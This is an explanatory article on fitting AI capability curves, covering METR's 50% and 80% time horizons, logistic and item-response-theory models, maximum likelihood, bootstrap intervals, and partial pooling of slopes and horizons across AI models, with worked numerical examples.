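# Bayesian hierarchical models for fitting AI capability curves across many models and tasks

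## Capability curves and the statistics they rest on

A Bayesian hierarchical model estimates many related quantities together, and estimates from the same data how similar they are. Evaluators of AI systems use these models to fit capability curves, which give a system's chance of completing a task as a function of the task's difficulty. They fit the curves to thousands of pass-or-fail results, then read a few numbers off each curve. The best known of these is the length of task that a system completes half the time.

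In this field, "model" can mean either an AI model, which is the system being tested, or a statistical model, which is a set of equations that an analyst assumes produced the results.

Most of the debate concerns one set of curves, from the research nonprofit METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time humans need for it, at which an AI model succeeds 50% of the time. In METR's original data, the horizon of the best AI models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. That trend has since appeared in forecasts, newspapers and arguments for slowing AI development.

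### One row per attempt

Each row of METR's data table is a run, meaning one attempt by one AI model at one task. The row records the AI model, the task, the run number, how long the task takes a skilled human, and whether an automatic scorer returned a pass or a fail.

The current debate mostly draws on METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a suite of 228 tasks from January 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists 66 very short software tasks; 157 software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks from HCAST; and 5 machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. The shortest task takes a human about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Similar tasks are grouped into families of 1 to 20 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 79 families.

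The human times come from paid professionals, who typically make about four timed attempts at each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. For 29% of the tasks, this gave no usable figure, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are rarest for the longest tasks, and only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have one.

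An AI model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so METR repeats each task, typically 8 times (6 according to METR's public description of its procedure). For example, Claude Opus 4.5 passed a RE-Bench task on scaling laws in 25% of its runs, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, passed it in 86%. Both models failed every run of another task, from HCAST.

Running each of the 26 AI models that Nguyen and Fithian analyse eight times on every task would produce about 47,000 rows, but those rows would cover only 228 tasks. The strongest models pass most of the short tasks, so evidence about their limits comes from a few dozen long ones. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's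 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks far longer than the original ones.

### From a score to a horizon

The percentage of tasks passed, the obvious summary of such a table, depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. An AI model that passes every task under eight hours and none of the longer ones would score 92% on METR's first suite, where 14 of the 170 tasks are that long. It would score 86% on the newer suite, which has 31 long tasks among 228.

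Percentage scores also have a ceiling. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes, and after that they no longer separate new AI models from one another. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can predict the benchmark scores of future AI models when the benchmarks hard enough to challenge them do not exist yet.

An AI model's success curve, p(t), gives its average probability of passing tasks of length t. The 50% horizon is the task length at which p(t) falls to 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it falls to 80%. In principle, adding long tasks to the suite should not change either horizon.

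When METR re-estimated the horizons of AI models on the newer suite, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to random noise in the runs. A horizon is in better units than a percentage, but it still depends on the tasks used to estimate it.

A horizon measures human working time, and AI models usually finish the tasks they pass several times faster. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may pass some two-hour tasks consistently and fail others consistently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around its horizon at the time. GPT-5 passed about a third of them in every run, failed about a third in every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

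### The logistic curve

The success curve needs a shape before anyone can read a horizon off it. METR uses the logistic function,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at x = 0, 88% at x = 2 and 12% at x = −2, and it flattens out towards 100% and 0% at the ends. METR's success curve is

p(t) = σ(β (ln h − ln t)),

where h is the 50% horizon, t is the task length and β is the slope. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing: the odds equal (h/t) raised to the power β. With β = 1, halving the task length doubles the odds.

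Solving for the length at which success is 80% gives h × (1/4)^(1/β). The 80% horizon therefore depends heavily on the slope. The following figures are for three hypothetical AI models that share a 50% horizon of one hour:

| Slope β | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 1 hour | Success at 4 hours | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 33% | 3 min 45 s |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 15 min |
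| 2 | 94% | 50% | 6% | 30 min |

The 50% horizons are identical and the 80% horizons differ by a factor of eight. (Slopes in the literature are not always on the same footing. Nguyen and Fithian use logarithms to base 2, which makes their slopes 0.69 times the ones here.)

Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out in January 2026 that an AI model's 80% horizon can go down when the model gets better at the long tasks it usually fails. This can happen because only two numbers describe the whole curve, so better results on long tasks make the best-fitting curve shallower.

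### Ability, difficulty and item response theory

The logistic curve predates AI evaluation. Item response theory (IRT) developed in educational testing, where, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it allowed comparisons between students who had taken different exams. IRT assigns each student an unobserved ability and each question an unobserved difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

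The simplest version bears the name of Georg Rasch, the Danish mathematician who published it in 1960. In the Rasch model, or one-parameter form, only the difference counts:

probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty).

Two AI models with abilities 0 and 1 succeed 50% and 73% of the time on a task of difficulty 0, and 12% and 27% of the time on a task of difficulty 2. On both tasks, the stronger model's odds of success are 2.7 times the weaker model's, and the same would be true on any other task.

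The two-parameter form adds a slope for each task:

probability of success = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)).

If the harder task has a slope of 2, the success rates on it become 1.8% and 12%, and the odds ratio rises to 7.4. The steeper a task's slope, the more sharply the task separates AI models of similar ability.

METR's curve fits this scheme, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, but it differs from the usual two-parameter form in two ways. Each AI model has its own slope, whereas the usual form gives each task its own. More importantly, METR bases difficulty on the human times instead of estimating it from the results, so it treats two tasks of the same length as equally hard.

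Abilities and difficulties have no natural units, since adding 5 to all of them leaves every predicted probability unchanged. METR fixes the scale by assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, which lets it report ability in minutes. This assumption can be checked by estimating difficulties from AI results and comparing them with human times. *BRIDGE* (2026) did this with a two-parameter fit across several benchmarks and found a linear relation. Nguyen and Fithian, working on METR's own tasks, found it close to linear except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises. If they are right, raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

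The use of IRT in AI evaluation is spreading beyond horizons. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, and found that about ten well-chosen questions could replace several of the full benchmarks.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

A small example covers most of the statistics. An AI model passes 6 of 8 runs at one task, and p is its unknown chance of passing. If p were 50%, exactly six passes would turn up 11% of the time. At 75% they would turn up 31% of the time, and at 90%, 15%. The likelihood is this probability of the observed result, viewed as a function of p:

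L(p) = 28 p⁶ (1 − p)².

The 28 is the number of orders in which six passes and two failures can occur. Maximum likelihood means choosing the p that makes L(p) largest, which here is 6/8, or 75%.

Fitting a success curve by maximum likelihood works the same way, but with more rows. Any trial values of h and β imply a probability p of passing for each row. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the observed outcomes, p for each pass and 1 − p for each failure, and searches for the h and β that give the largest product.

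A Bayesian analysis adds a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst thinks about the pass rate p before seeing the runs. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, the distribution of p after the runs. The usual prior for a pass rate is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which has the same effect as having already observed a passes and b failures. After 6 passes in 8 runs, the posterior mean is (a + 6) / (a + b + 8). Setting a = b = 1 makes every value of p equally likely beforehand, while a = b = 5 expresses a fairly firm expectation that p is near one half.

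| Method | Estimate of p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 75% | 35% to 97% (confidence) |
| Flat prior, a = b = 1 | 70% | 40% to 93% (credible) |
| Prior near one half, a = b = 5 | 61% | 38% to 82% (credible) |

With only eight runs, the estimate is very uncertain whichever prior is used. The stronger prior pulls the estimate towards one half and narrows the interval. This improves the estimate if the prior is sound, but otherwise makes it look more precise than it is.

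The two kinds of interval also mean different things. The lower end of the confidence interval, 35%, is the value of p at which six or more passes would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the value at which six or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time. If an evaluator repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval this way each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true p. This guarantee is about the procedure, not the probability that p lies in this particular interval. If one accepts the prior and the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that p lies in the 95% credible interval. METR publishes 95% confidence intervals for its horizons and Epoch AI publishes 90% credible intervals for its index, so a reader cannot compare their widths directly.

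The example treats the eight runs as independent, which is reasonable for a single task. But they are not eight separate pieces of evidence about all tasks of that length. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if METR's runs were independent given the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI model at one task would be all passes or all failures. The actual share is 83%. An AI model tends to pass or fail a given task consistently, so a ninth run on the same task adds much less evidence about tasks of that length than a run on a new task would.

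### Separate fits and joint fits

With many AI models, an analyst has many slopes and horizons to estimate and must decide how far evidence about one may inform another. With no pooling, the analyst estimates each AI model's parameters from its own runs alone. Complete pooling forces a parameter, such as the slope, to take the same value for every AI model. Partial pooling treats each AI model's parameter as a draw from a common distribution and estimates its centre and spread from the data, which makes the statistical model hierarchical. In a hierarchical fit, a prior near one half, like the one in the table above, would come from the other AI models and tasks.

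METR estimates its standard time horizons without pooling. In a March 2026 review of alternatives, it found that most reasonable changes to the analysis left the results within the published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR had not yet explored Bayesian fits thoroughly, but thought they were unlikely to change the results more than that.

A month earlier, Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, had refitted METR's data with a Bayesian IRT model and concluded that the published 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long, and that the data are not sufficient to distinguish exponential growth from something faster. Epoch AI has meanwhile moved its own capability index to a Bayesian fit, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, justifies the change by its better-founded uncertainty estimates.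 It is still unsettled which published conclusions about single AI models, the gaps between them and the pace of progress change when one joint fit replaces the separate ones, and how much of any change comes from the pooling itself.

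## Fitting each AI model separately by maximum likelihood

METR's standard horizons come from a separate, or independent, fit for each AI model.

### The weighted likelihood

The curve is the logistic one, p(t) = σ(β (ln h − ln t)), and each AI model has its own horizon h and slope β. METR first averages an AI model's runs at each task into a success rate S, so 6 passes in 8 runs become 0.75. It then searches for the h and β that maximise

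Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)].

The sum runs over the tasks, p is the curve's prediction for each task, and w is the task's weight. Apart from the weights, this is the likelihood after taking the logarithm, which turns a long product into a sum. For a task with S = 0.75, a prediction of 75% contributes −0.56, the best possible value. A prediction of 80% is almost as good, at −0.57, but 99% contributes −1.16. Because the formula uses success rates, a task with eight runs counts no more than a task with six.

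Each task has weight w = 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A task alone in its family has a weight of 1. In a family of 20, each task has a weight of 0.22, and the whole family counts for about 4.5 single tasks. This is a compromise between treating 20 similar tasks as 20 separate pieces of evidence and treating them as one. The weights make little practical difference, since METR found that dropping them changes horizons by less than 10%.

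Each term in the log-likelihood contains the h and β of only one AI model. With 26 AI models, the log-likelihood therefore splits into 26 sums that can be maximised separately, so GPT-5's results have no effect on the curve for Claude Opus 4.6.

Nguyen and Fithian describe the same procedure as a weighted logistic regression for each AI model. Without the weights, the regression would be exact maximum likelihood if all runs were independent given the task lengths. They call this independence assumption "certainly wrong", but say the success curves may still be right.

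At the best-fitting values, the derivatives of the log-likelihood are zero, which gives two conditions:

Σ w (S − p) = 0 and Σ w (S − p) ln t = 0.

The first condition means that the curve predicts the same weighted average success rate as the AI model achieved. The second means that the curve's errors have no overall trend with task length. Much of the fit's odd behaviour follows from these conditions.

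### The bootstrap

METR gets its confidence intervals from a hierarchical bootstrap, which makes new suites by redrawing from the existing one. Each repetition has four steps:

1. Draw 79 families at random from the 79 in the suite, with replacement, so that some families come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Within each of those families, redraw the tasks in the same way.
3. Within each of those tasks, redraw the runs.
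4. Recompute the weights, refit h and β, and record the horizon.

After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons gives the interval. Each family has a 37% chance of being absent from a given repetition, so the horizons vary a lot if they depend on a few families. Redrawing the runs changes the horizons much less, because an AI model usually passes all its runs at a task or fails them all, so the redrawn results are the same as the originals.

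METR's bootstrap intervals cover random variation in the choice of tasks and the runs. They leave out uncertainty about the shape of the curve and treat the task lengths as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times widens the intervals by 14%. METR also runs the bootstrap separately for each AI model. Two AI models' errors are related because both attempted the same tasks, so their published intervals do not give the uncertainty in the gap between them.

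### Horizons at other success rates

The fitted curve gives a horizon for any success rate p, not only for 50% and 80%. Since the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, turning both sides upside down gives 1/p − 1 = (t/h)^β, and solving for t gives

p-horizon = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At p = 50% the slope drops out, and the further p rises above that, the more the slope matters. The following horizons are for two hypothetical AI models with h = 240 minutes:

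| Success rate | Horizon with β = 0.6 | Horizon with β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 90% | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 46 seconds |

A modest difference in slope changes the 80% horizon by a factor of 1.8 and the 99% horizon by a factor of almost 7. METR says it does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks or a different method could shift them considerably.

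### The case for separate fits

The independent fit is simple. It has two parameters for each AI model and requires no prior, and any statistics package can run it. METR publishes its analysis code and the raw results. Adding a newly released AI model does not change the estimates for older ones, and a problem in one AI model's runs affects only that model's horizon estimate. The fit also does not use release dates, so it does not build in the upward trend on METR's chart.

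Other researchers also fit AI models separately. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), which introduces a test environment for AI assistants, includes a separate curve for each of eight AI models in each of six task families. Its measure of task length is the number of actions in a reference solution. There are 120 tasks, or about 20 per curve, and with so few, maximum likelihood can break down completely. If an AI model passes every task below some length and fails every task above it, a steeper slope always fits better, and no finite value is best. *InteractiveWorld* avoids this with Firth's version of logistic regression, which adds a small penalty that keeps the slope finite. (METR's code also penalised steep slopes until March 2026, but by mistake.)

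### Failures on very short tasks

METR's results have the opposite problem. Strong AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, but the logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, it predicts 99.9% success on a one-minute task.

METR gives the example of an AI model that achieves 90% on tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%. Each such task lowers the log-likelihood by 0.37 compared with a correct prediction. Predicting 70% for a task near the horizon that the AI model passes half the time lowers it by only 0.09. A miss of 10 percentage points on an easy task therefore counts four times as much as a miss of 20 points near the horizon.

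The fitted slope becomes shallower, which lowers the predictions for short tasks. The average prediction still has to match the average success rate, so the predictions for long tasks rise. When an AI model's horizon is near the top of the suite's range of task lengths, this makes the estimated 50% horizon longer, with few longer tasks to constrain it, and the 80% horizon shorter.

METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting all its attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours. The p-horizon formula implies that the slope rose from about 0.6 to above 0.9.

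Only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because it was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. The 66 very short software tasks are also unlikely to be the main cause, since removing them changes horizons by less than 10%. This suggests that the main cause is failures on tasks that take a few minutes.

### The end of the suite

The fit can locate a horizon only if the AI model fails some tasks and passes others. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

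Its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, around an estimate of 12 hours. The upper end is more than five times the estimate and over twice the length of the longest task. Many bootstrap repetitions leave out some of the families containing long tasks that the model failed, and then very little in the redrawn suite rules out a horizon of several days.

Joel Becker of METR described how much depends on individual tasks in an interview with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Becker said that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. (The 14.5 hours was METR's figure before it corrected the penalty.)

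Adding long tasks narrows the interval. On the original suite, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of 11. On the newer suite it runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, a factor of about 4, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But the interval for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, spans a factor of 12. Extending the suite further is expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimated that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

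METR found the same sensitivity when it compared public and private tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public: one of the very short tasks, 28 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. AI developers could have trained on these, deliberately or not, so METR refitted the curves on the private tasks alone. Most 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5 to 10%, although the 80% horizons changed more. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

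The RE-Bench tasks account for almost all of that fall. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at a task on reinforcement learning for a small chatbot, which Opus 4.5 had never passed. Success rates on two other tasks rose from 25% and 50% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks, so METR thinks the RE-Bench scores are genuine and that the fall shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. If METR is right, cheating did not inflate the published 12 hours, but the figure depends heavily on how many optimisation tasks the suite happens to include.

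### Other curves

In the March 2026 review for METR, Barry also refitted the data in eleven other ways, mostly to see what happens when failures on easy tasks count for less.

Some of the alternatives change the curve. One multiplies every logistic prediction by 0.995, so even the easiest task has a 1-in-200 chance of failure, a figure loosely based on research into human error. A beta-binomial version adds to this by letting an AI model's true success rate on a task vary around the curve, instead of treating repeated runs as independent. The Cauchy curve, ½ + arctan(x)/π, approaches 100% much more slowly, giving about 95% where the logistic gives 99.9%.

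Two alternatives, one with a logistic curve and one with a Cauchy curve, minimise squared error instead of maximising the likelihood. Predicting 99.9% when the truth is 90% gives a squared error of about 0.01, and predicting 70% when the truth is 50% gives 0.04. The second error, which is near the horizon, therefore counts for more, whereas the first counts for more under the likelihood.

Four more alternatives assume no particular formula and estimate the success rate at each task length mainly from tasks of similar length: a local regression, a rolling average, and two curves that can only fall as tasks get longer, one smooth and one stepwise. Another alternative keeps the logistic curve but gives every AI model the same slope, and it predicted held-out tasks best.

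The remaining alternative is the Weibull curve from survival analysis, exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. It treats failure as an event that can happen at any point during the task. If κ is 1, the risk of failure per human-hour of work is constant, and if κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports earlier estimates of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for humans. Some analysts have taken these estimates as evidence that the risk falls.

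The paper objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose the risk of failure is constant at 0.1 per hour on half of all tasks and at 1 per hour on the rest. Average success is then 64% on one-hour tasks, 48% on two-hour tasks and 40% on three-hour tasks. With a single constant risk, 64% at one hour would imply 41% at two hours and 26% at three. The average curve flattens even though the risk is constant within each task. A Weibull curve can therefore describe success rates well without showing how AI models fail.

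Across all these methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varies by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The horizons of most other AI models vary less. The shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours, and the Weibull curve gives about 11 hours.

A factor of 1.5 is small next to an interval from 5 to 66 hours, but the differences are systematic. For recent AI models, the alternatives mostly lower the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and raise the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. METR's standard fit is therefore near one edge of the range, and more runs on the same tasks would not move it towards the middle. The data also do not clearly favour one curve over the others. The local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the logistic versions predicted held-out task families about equally well, though the shared slope did better.

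### Fourteen tasks

The shortage of tasks was a problem even before AI models reached the end of the suite. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, pointed out that the best AI models' horizons had been between one and four hours that year, and that the original suite had only 14 tasks in this range.

Its main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a published horizon of 59 minutes. The model passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours, but none on tasks of two to four hours. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. The zero pulled the fitted logistic curve well below the actual success rates on tasks from half an hour to two hours. The author suspected that Anthropic had avoided training on cybersecurity because of the danger of misuse. If so, the 59-minute horizon partly reflects a weakness in one subject. A developer could also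 raise its model's horizon by training on the same kinds of task as HCAST, even unintentionally, because HCAST's task descriptions are public.

The author also questioned whether horizons add much to plain accuracy. Assuming a slope of 0.7 for every AI model, and using only overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths, the author recovered the same exponential trend. This works because, once the slope is fixed, the first of the two conditions above is enough to determine h, and that condition depends on the AI model's average success rate, not on which tasks it passed.

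A small difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in horizon. The range from one second to 30 hours spans about 17 doublings, so if tasks are spread evenly over it on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the horizon adds about 6 percentage points to the average score. This agrees with a comparison in the replies to the essay, where Opus 4.5 scored 75% and had roughly twice the horizon of GPT-5, which scored 70%, and three times that of o3, which scored 66%.

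The author also suggested that the logistic formula makes the exponential trend almost inevitable, but the replies give fairly convincing evidence against this. A METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a straight line in log task length and still found exponential growth, which they attributed to steady gains in score on tasks whose lengths are spread roughly evenly on a log scale. Another commenter used local regression and found a similar trend, but with wider intervals. Local regression estimates the horizon using only tasks close to it, while the logistic fit also uses an AI model's results on much shorter and longer tasks. Because so few tasks are near the horizon, much of the precision in an independent fit comes from assuming that the formula is right.

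## Sharing information across AI models by partial pooling

If separate fits give one AI model a slope of 0.5 while two dozen others cluster around 0.7, the difference may be real, or it may come from a few unlucky failures on short tasks. Partial pooling pulls the 0.5 toward 0.7 by an amount that depends on how much slopes vary among AI models compared with how uncertain this model's slope is.

### The hierarchical model for slopes

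The statistical model has two levels. At the upper level, the true slopes of the AI models follow a normal distribution:

βⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

Here βⱼ is the slope of AI model j, μ is the average slope, and τ is the spread, the typical distance of a true slope from the average. At the lower level, the separate fit gives an estimate bⱼ, which misses the true slope by a random error with standard error sⱼ:

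bⱼ ~ Normal(βⱼ, sⱼ²).

Nobody knows μ and τ in advance, so the analyst estimates them from all the AI models together. (A full fit uses the pass-or-fail results in place of the second line, but the normal version leads to a simple formula.)

Take μ and τ as known for the moment, and drop the subscripts. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and taking the logarithm gives, apart from a constant,

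−(b − β)² / 2s² − (β − μ)² / 2τ².

The first term falls as β moves away from the AI model's own estimate, and the second falls as β moves away from the average. At the peak the derivative is zero, so (b − β)/s² = (β − μ)/τ². Solving for β gives

β = w b + (1 − w) μ, with w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

The log posterior is quadratic, so the posterior is normal and this peak is also its mean. The posterior variance is w s², which is always smaller than the separate estimate's variance, s². The weight w is close to 1 when the standard error s is much smaller than the spread of the true slopes, and close to 0 when s is much larger.

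*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the same structure to AI systems that grade other systems' output. Each slope relates the AI judge's scores to human scores under one marking scheme. With only five human-scored examples, the data barely constrain a single scheme's slope, so s is very large and the pooled slope is close to the other schemes' average slope. The paper also proposes treating a slope below about 0.3 as a warning that the judge no longer tracks human opinion. With so few examples, pooling would delay that warning, because it also moves a bad judge's slope towards the average.

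### A worked example

We return to the AI model with a separate slope of 0.5 and set μ = 0.7 and τ = 0.1. Its 50% horizon stays at 240 minutes throughout.

| Fit | Weight w | Slope | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 0.50 | 15 min |
| Partial pooling, s = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 24 min |
| Partial pooling, s = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 29 min |
| Complete pooling | 0 | 0.70 | 33 min |

Partial pooling narrows the interval more than it shifts the estimate. With s = 0.2, the 95% interval for the slope from the separate fit runs from 0.11 to 0.89, which puts the 80% horizon between a fraction of a second and 51 minutes. After partial pooling, the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.84, which puts the 80% horizon between 14 and 46 minutes.

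A real fit would re-estimate the 50% horizon along with the slope, which matters a great deal when the horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Figures from METR imply that using one common slope for all AI models raises Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon from about 1 hour 10 minutes to 1 hour 36 minutes and lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes. They also imply a common slope of about 0.84, compared with 0.6 when Opus 4.6 is fitted separately. Pooling only the slopes cuts this 50% horizon by 30%, because a steeper curve with the same average success rate predicts fewer passes on long tasks.

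### How similar the slopes are

In the March 2026 review for METR, Barry arrived at the common slope by starting from METR's mistaken penalty, which pulled every slope towards zero. Nothing justified that, but pulling the slopes towards their average seemed reasonable. A penalty on the squared distance from the average is the same as the second term of the log posterior above, so a stronger penalty means a smaller τ. Barry found that predictions for held-out task families kept improving as the penalty grew. The limiting case, with τ = 0 and the same slope for all models, scored best on both measures of error.

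Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison in October 2026 with 26 AI models. The common slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 combinations of scoring rule and task weighting. The exception was the score for horizons around the 50% level with all tasks weighted equally. Nguyen and Fithian adopted the common slope as their baseline in place of METR's standard fit. Their result confirms Barry's calculation, but both analyses used METR's tasks, so it is not independent evidence about slopes in general.

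A common slope can have a smaller expected error than separate slopes even when the true slopes differ. If the statistical model is right and μ is known, the expected squared error is s² for a separate slope, τ² for a common slope and w s² for a partially pooled one. The common slope therefore does better than separate slopes whenever τ is smaller than s, meaning that true slopes differ by less than the typical error in measuring them. Barry's steady improvement suggests that τ is well below s, but held-out tasks cannot distinguish a small τ from zero. With s = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, the typical errors are 0.2 for separate slopes, 0.05 for a common slope and 0.049 for partial pooling, and 228 tasks are too few to detect the difference between the last two.

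The result also fits general experience with pooling. *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) calls complete pooling a natural first choice because it has the fewest parameters and predicts unseen data more robustly than no pooling.

Published horizons give a rough upper limit on τ. In the comments on a forum post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one reader listed the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon for 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The ratios run from 3.5 to 6.8. Since the ratio equals 4^(1/β), the slopes run from 1.11 down to 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Separate estimates vary both because true slopes differ and because each estimate has an error, so their variance is roughly τ² + s². That puts τ at about 0.1 or less for these AI models, and if s is itself near 0.1, the errors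 alone could account for all the variation. (The ratios predate METR's correction of the penalty, which had made the slopes slightly too shallow.)

*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Toby Ord, February 2026) discusses Weibull fits to METR's data, which show a similar pattern. The shape parameter κ, which is roughly analogous to the slope, clustered around 0.6 and changed little over the years, while nearly all the improvement was in the time scale.

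### The most capable AI models

A common slope would mislead if slopes drifted over time, and participants in the same forum thread disagree about whether they do. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* regressed slope on release date and found that curves were getting shallower. The trend was statistically significant for OpenAI's models (p of about 0.04), but across all developers it was significant only when Claude Opus 4.5 was included. The reader who compiled the list of ratios saw no consistent trend. On that list, the drift depends almost entirely on GPT-3.5, the oldest entry. The five versions of GPT-4 have an average slope of 0.86, and the six later AI models average 0.85.

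Opus 4.5's low slope is harder to dismiss. Its 50% horizon was 10.6 times its 80% horizon, which implies a slope of 0.59, and Opus 4.6 has about the same slope on METR's newer suite. Recent Claude models may be less reliable on short tasks than their 50% horizons suggest, but the shortage of long tasks or a few failures on easy tasks could also produce such slopes. Ord expected the Weibull fit to give Opus 4.5 an unusual shape parameter, but it was similar to those of other AI models. This puzzled Ord, who suspected noise in the results for a single AI model.

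The common slope may be wrong for the one or two most capable AI models despite its success overall, because the held-out scores average over all the models. Pooling also changes the slopes of those top models most, since s is largest where few tasks lie beyond the horizon. If the shallow slope of Opus 4.6 is real, the common slope overstates its 80% horizon by more than a third.

Another drawback of complete pooling is that a chart of 80% horizons adds no information to a chart of 50% horizons. With a slope of 0.84 for every AI model, each 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 5.2. Partial pooling with a small τ predicts almost as well and still allows an AI model to have an unusual slope if there is enough evidence for it.

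### Pooling horizons

The upper level of the hierarchy assumes that AI models are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher value from one model than from another. This assumption is defensible for slopes but false for horizons, because anyone who knows the release dates would expect a longer horizon from Opus 4.6 than from GPT-4.

Partial pooling that ignores release dates can make the estimated horizon of a recent AI model too low. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard error of about 0.64 in the logarithm of the horizon, if we treat the interval as symmetric on that scale. Suppose that the horizons in the dataset centre on one hour with τ = 1.6 in the logarithm, so that about two-thirds of them fall between 12 minutes and 5 hours. The weight on the AI model's own estimate is then 0.86, and pooling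 lowers the estimate from 12 hours to 8.5. This reduction is unjustified because it comes from the old AI models that happen to be in the dataset, and adding more of them would lower the estimate further.

The remedy is to replace the fixed average with a trend. If m(d) is the predicted log horizon of an AI model released on date d, the upper level becomes

ln hⱼ ~ Normal(m(dⱼ), τ²).

With a trend in the hierarchy, the analyst only has to treat the AI models' deviations from it as exchangeable. Moss fitted such a hierarchy to METR's data, with a trend in ability and a random deviation for each AI model.

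Pooling toward a trend can hide a real jump in capability. Suppose the trend predicts 6 hours for a new AI model, the spread around the trend is τ = 0.4, and the AI model's true horizon is 12 hours. Even if its separate estimate is exactly 12 hours, a standard error of 0.64 gives that estimate a weight of only 0.28, so the pooled horizon is 7.3 hours and most of the doubling is lost. With enough new long tasks to cut the standard error to 0.2, the pooled horizon would be 10.4 hours. The pull toward the trend is therefore strongest just after the release of an AI model too capable for the existing tasks to measure precisely, which is when people most want to know whether something unusual has happened.

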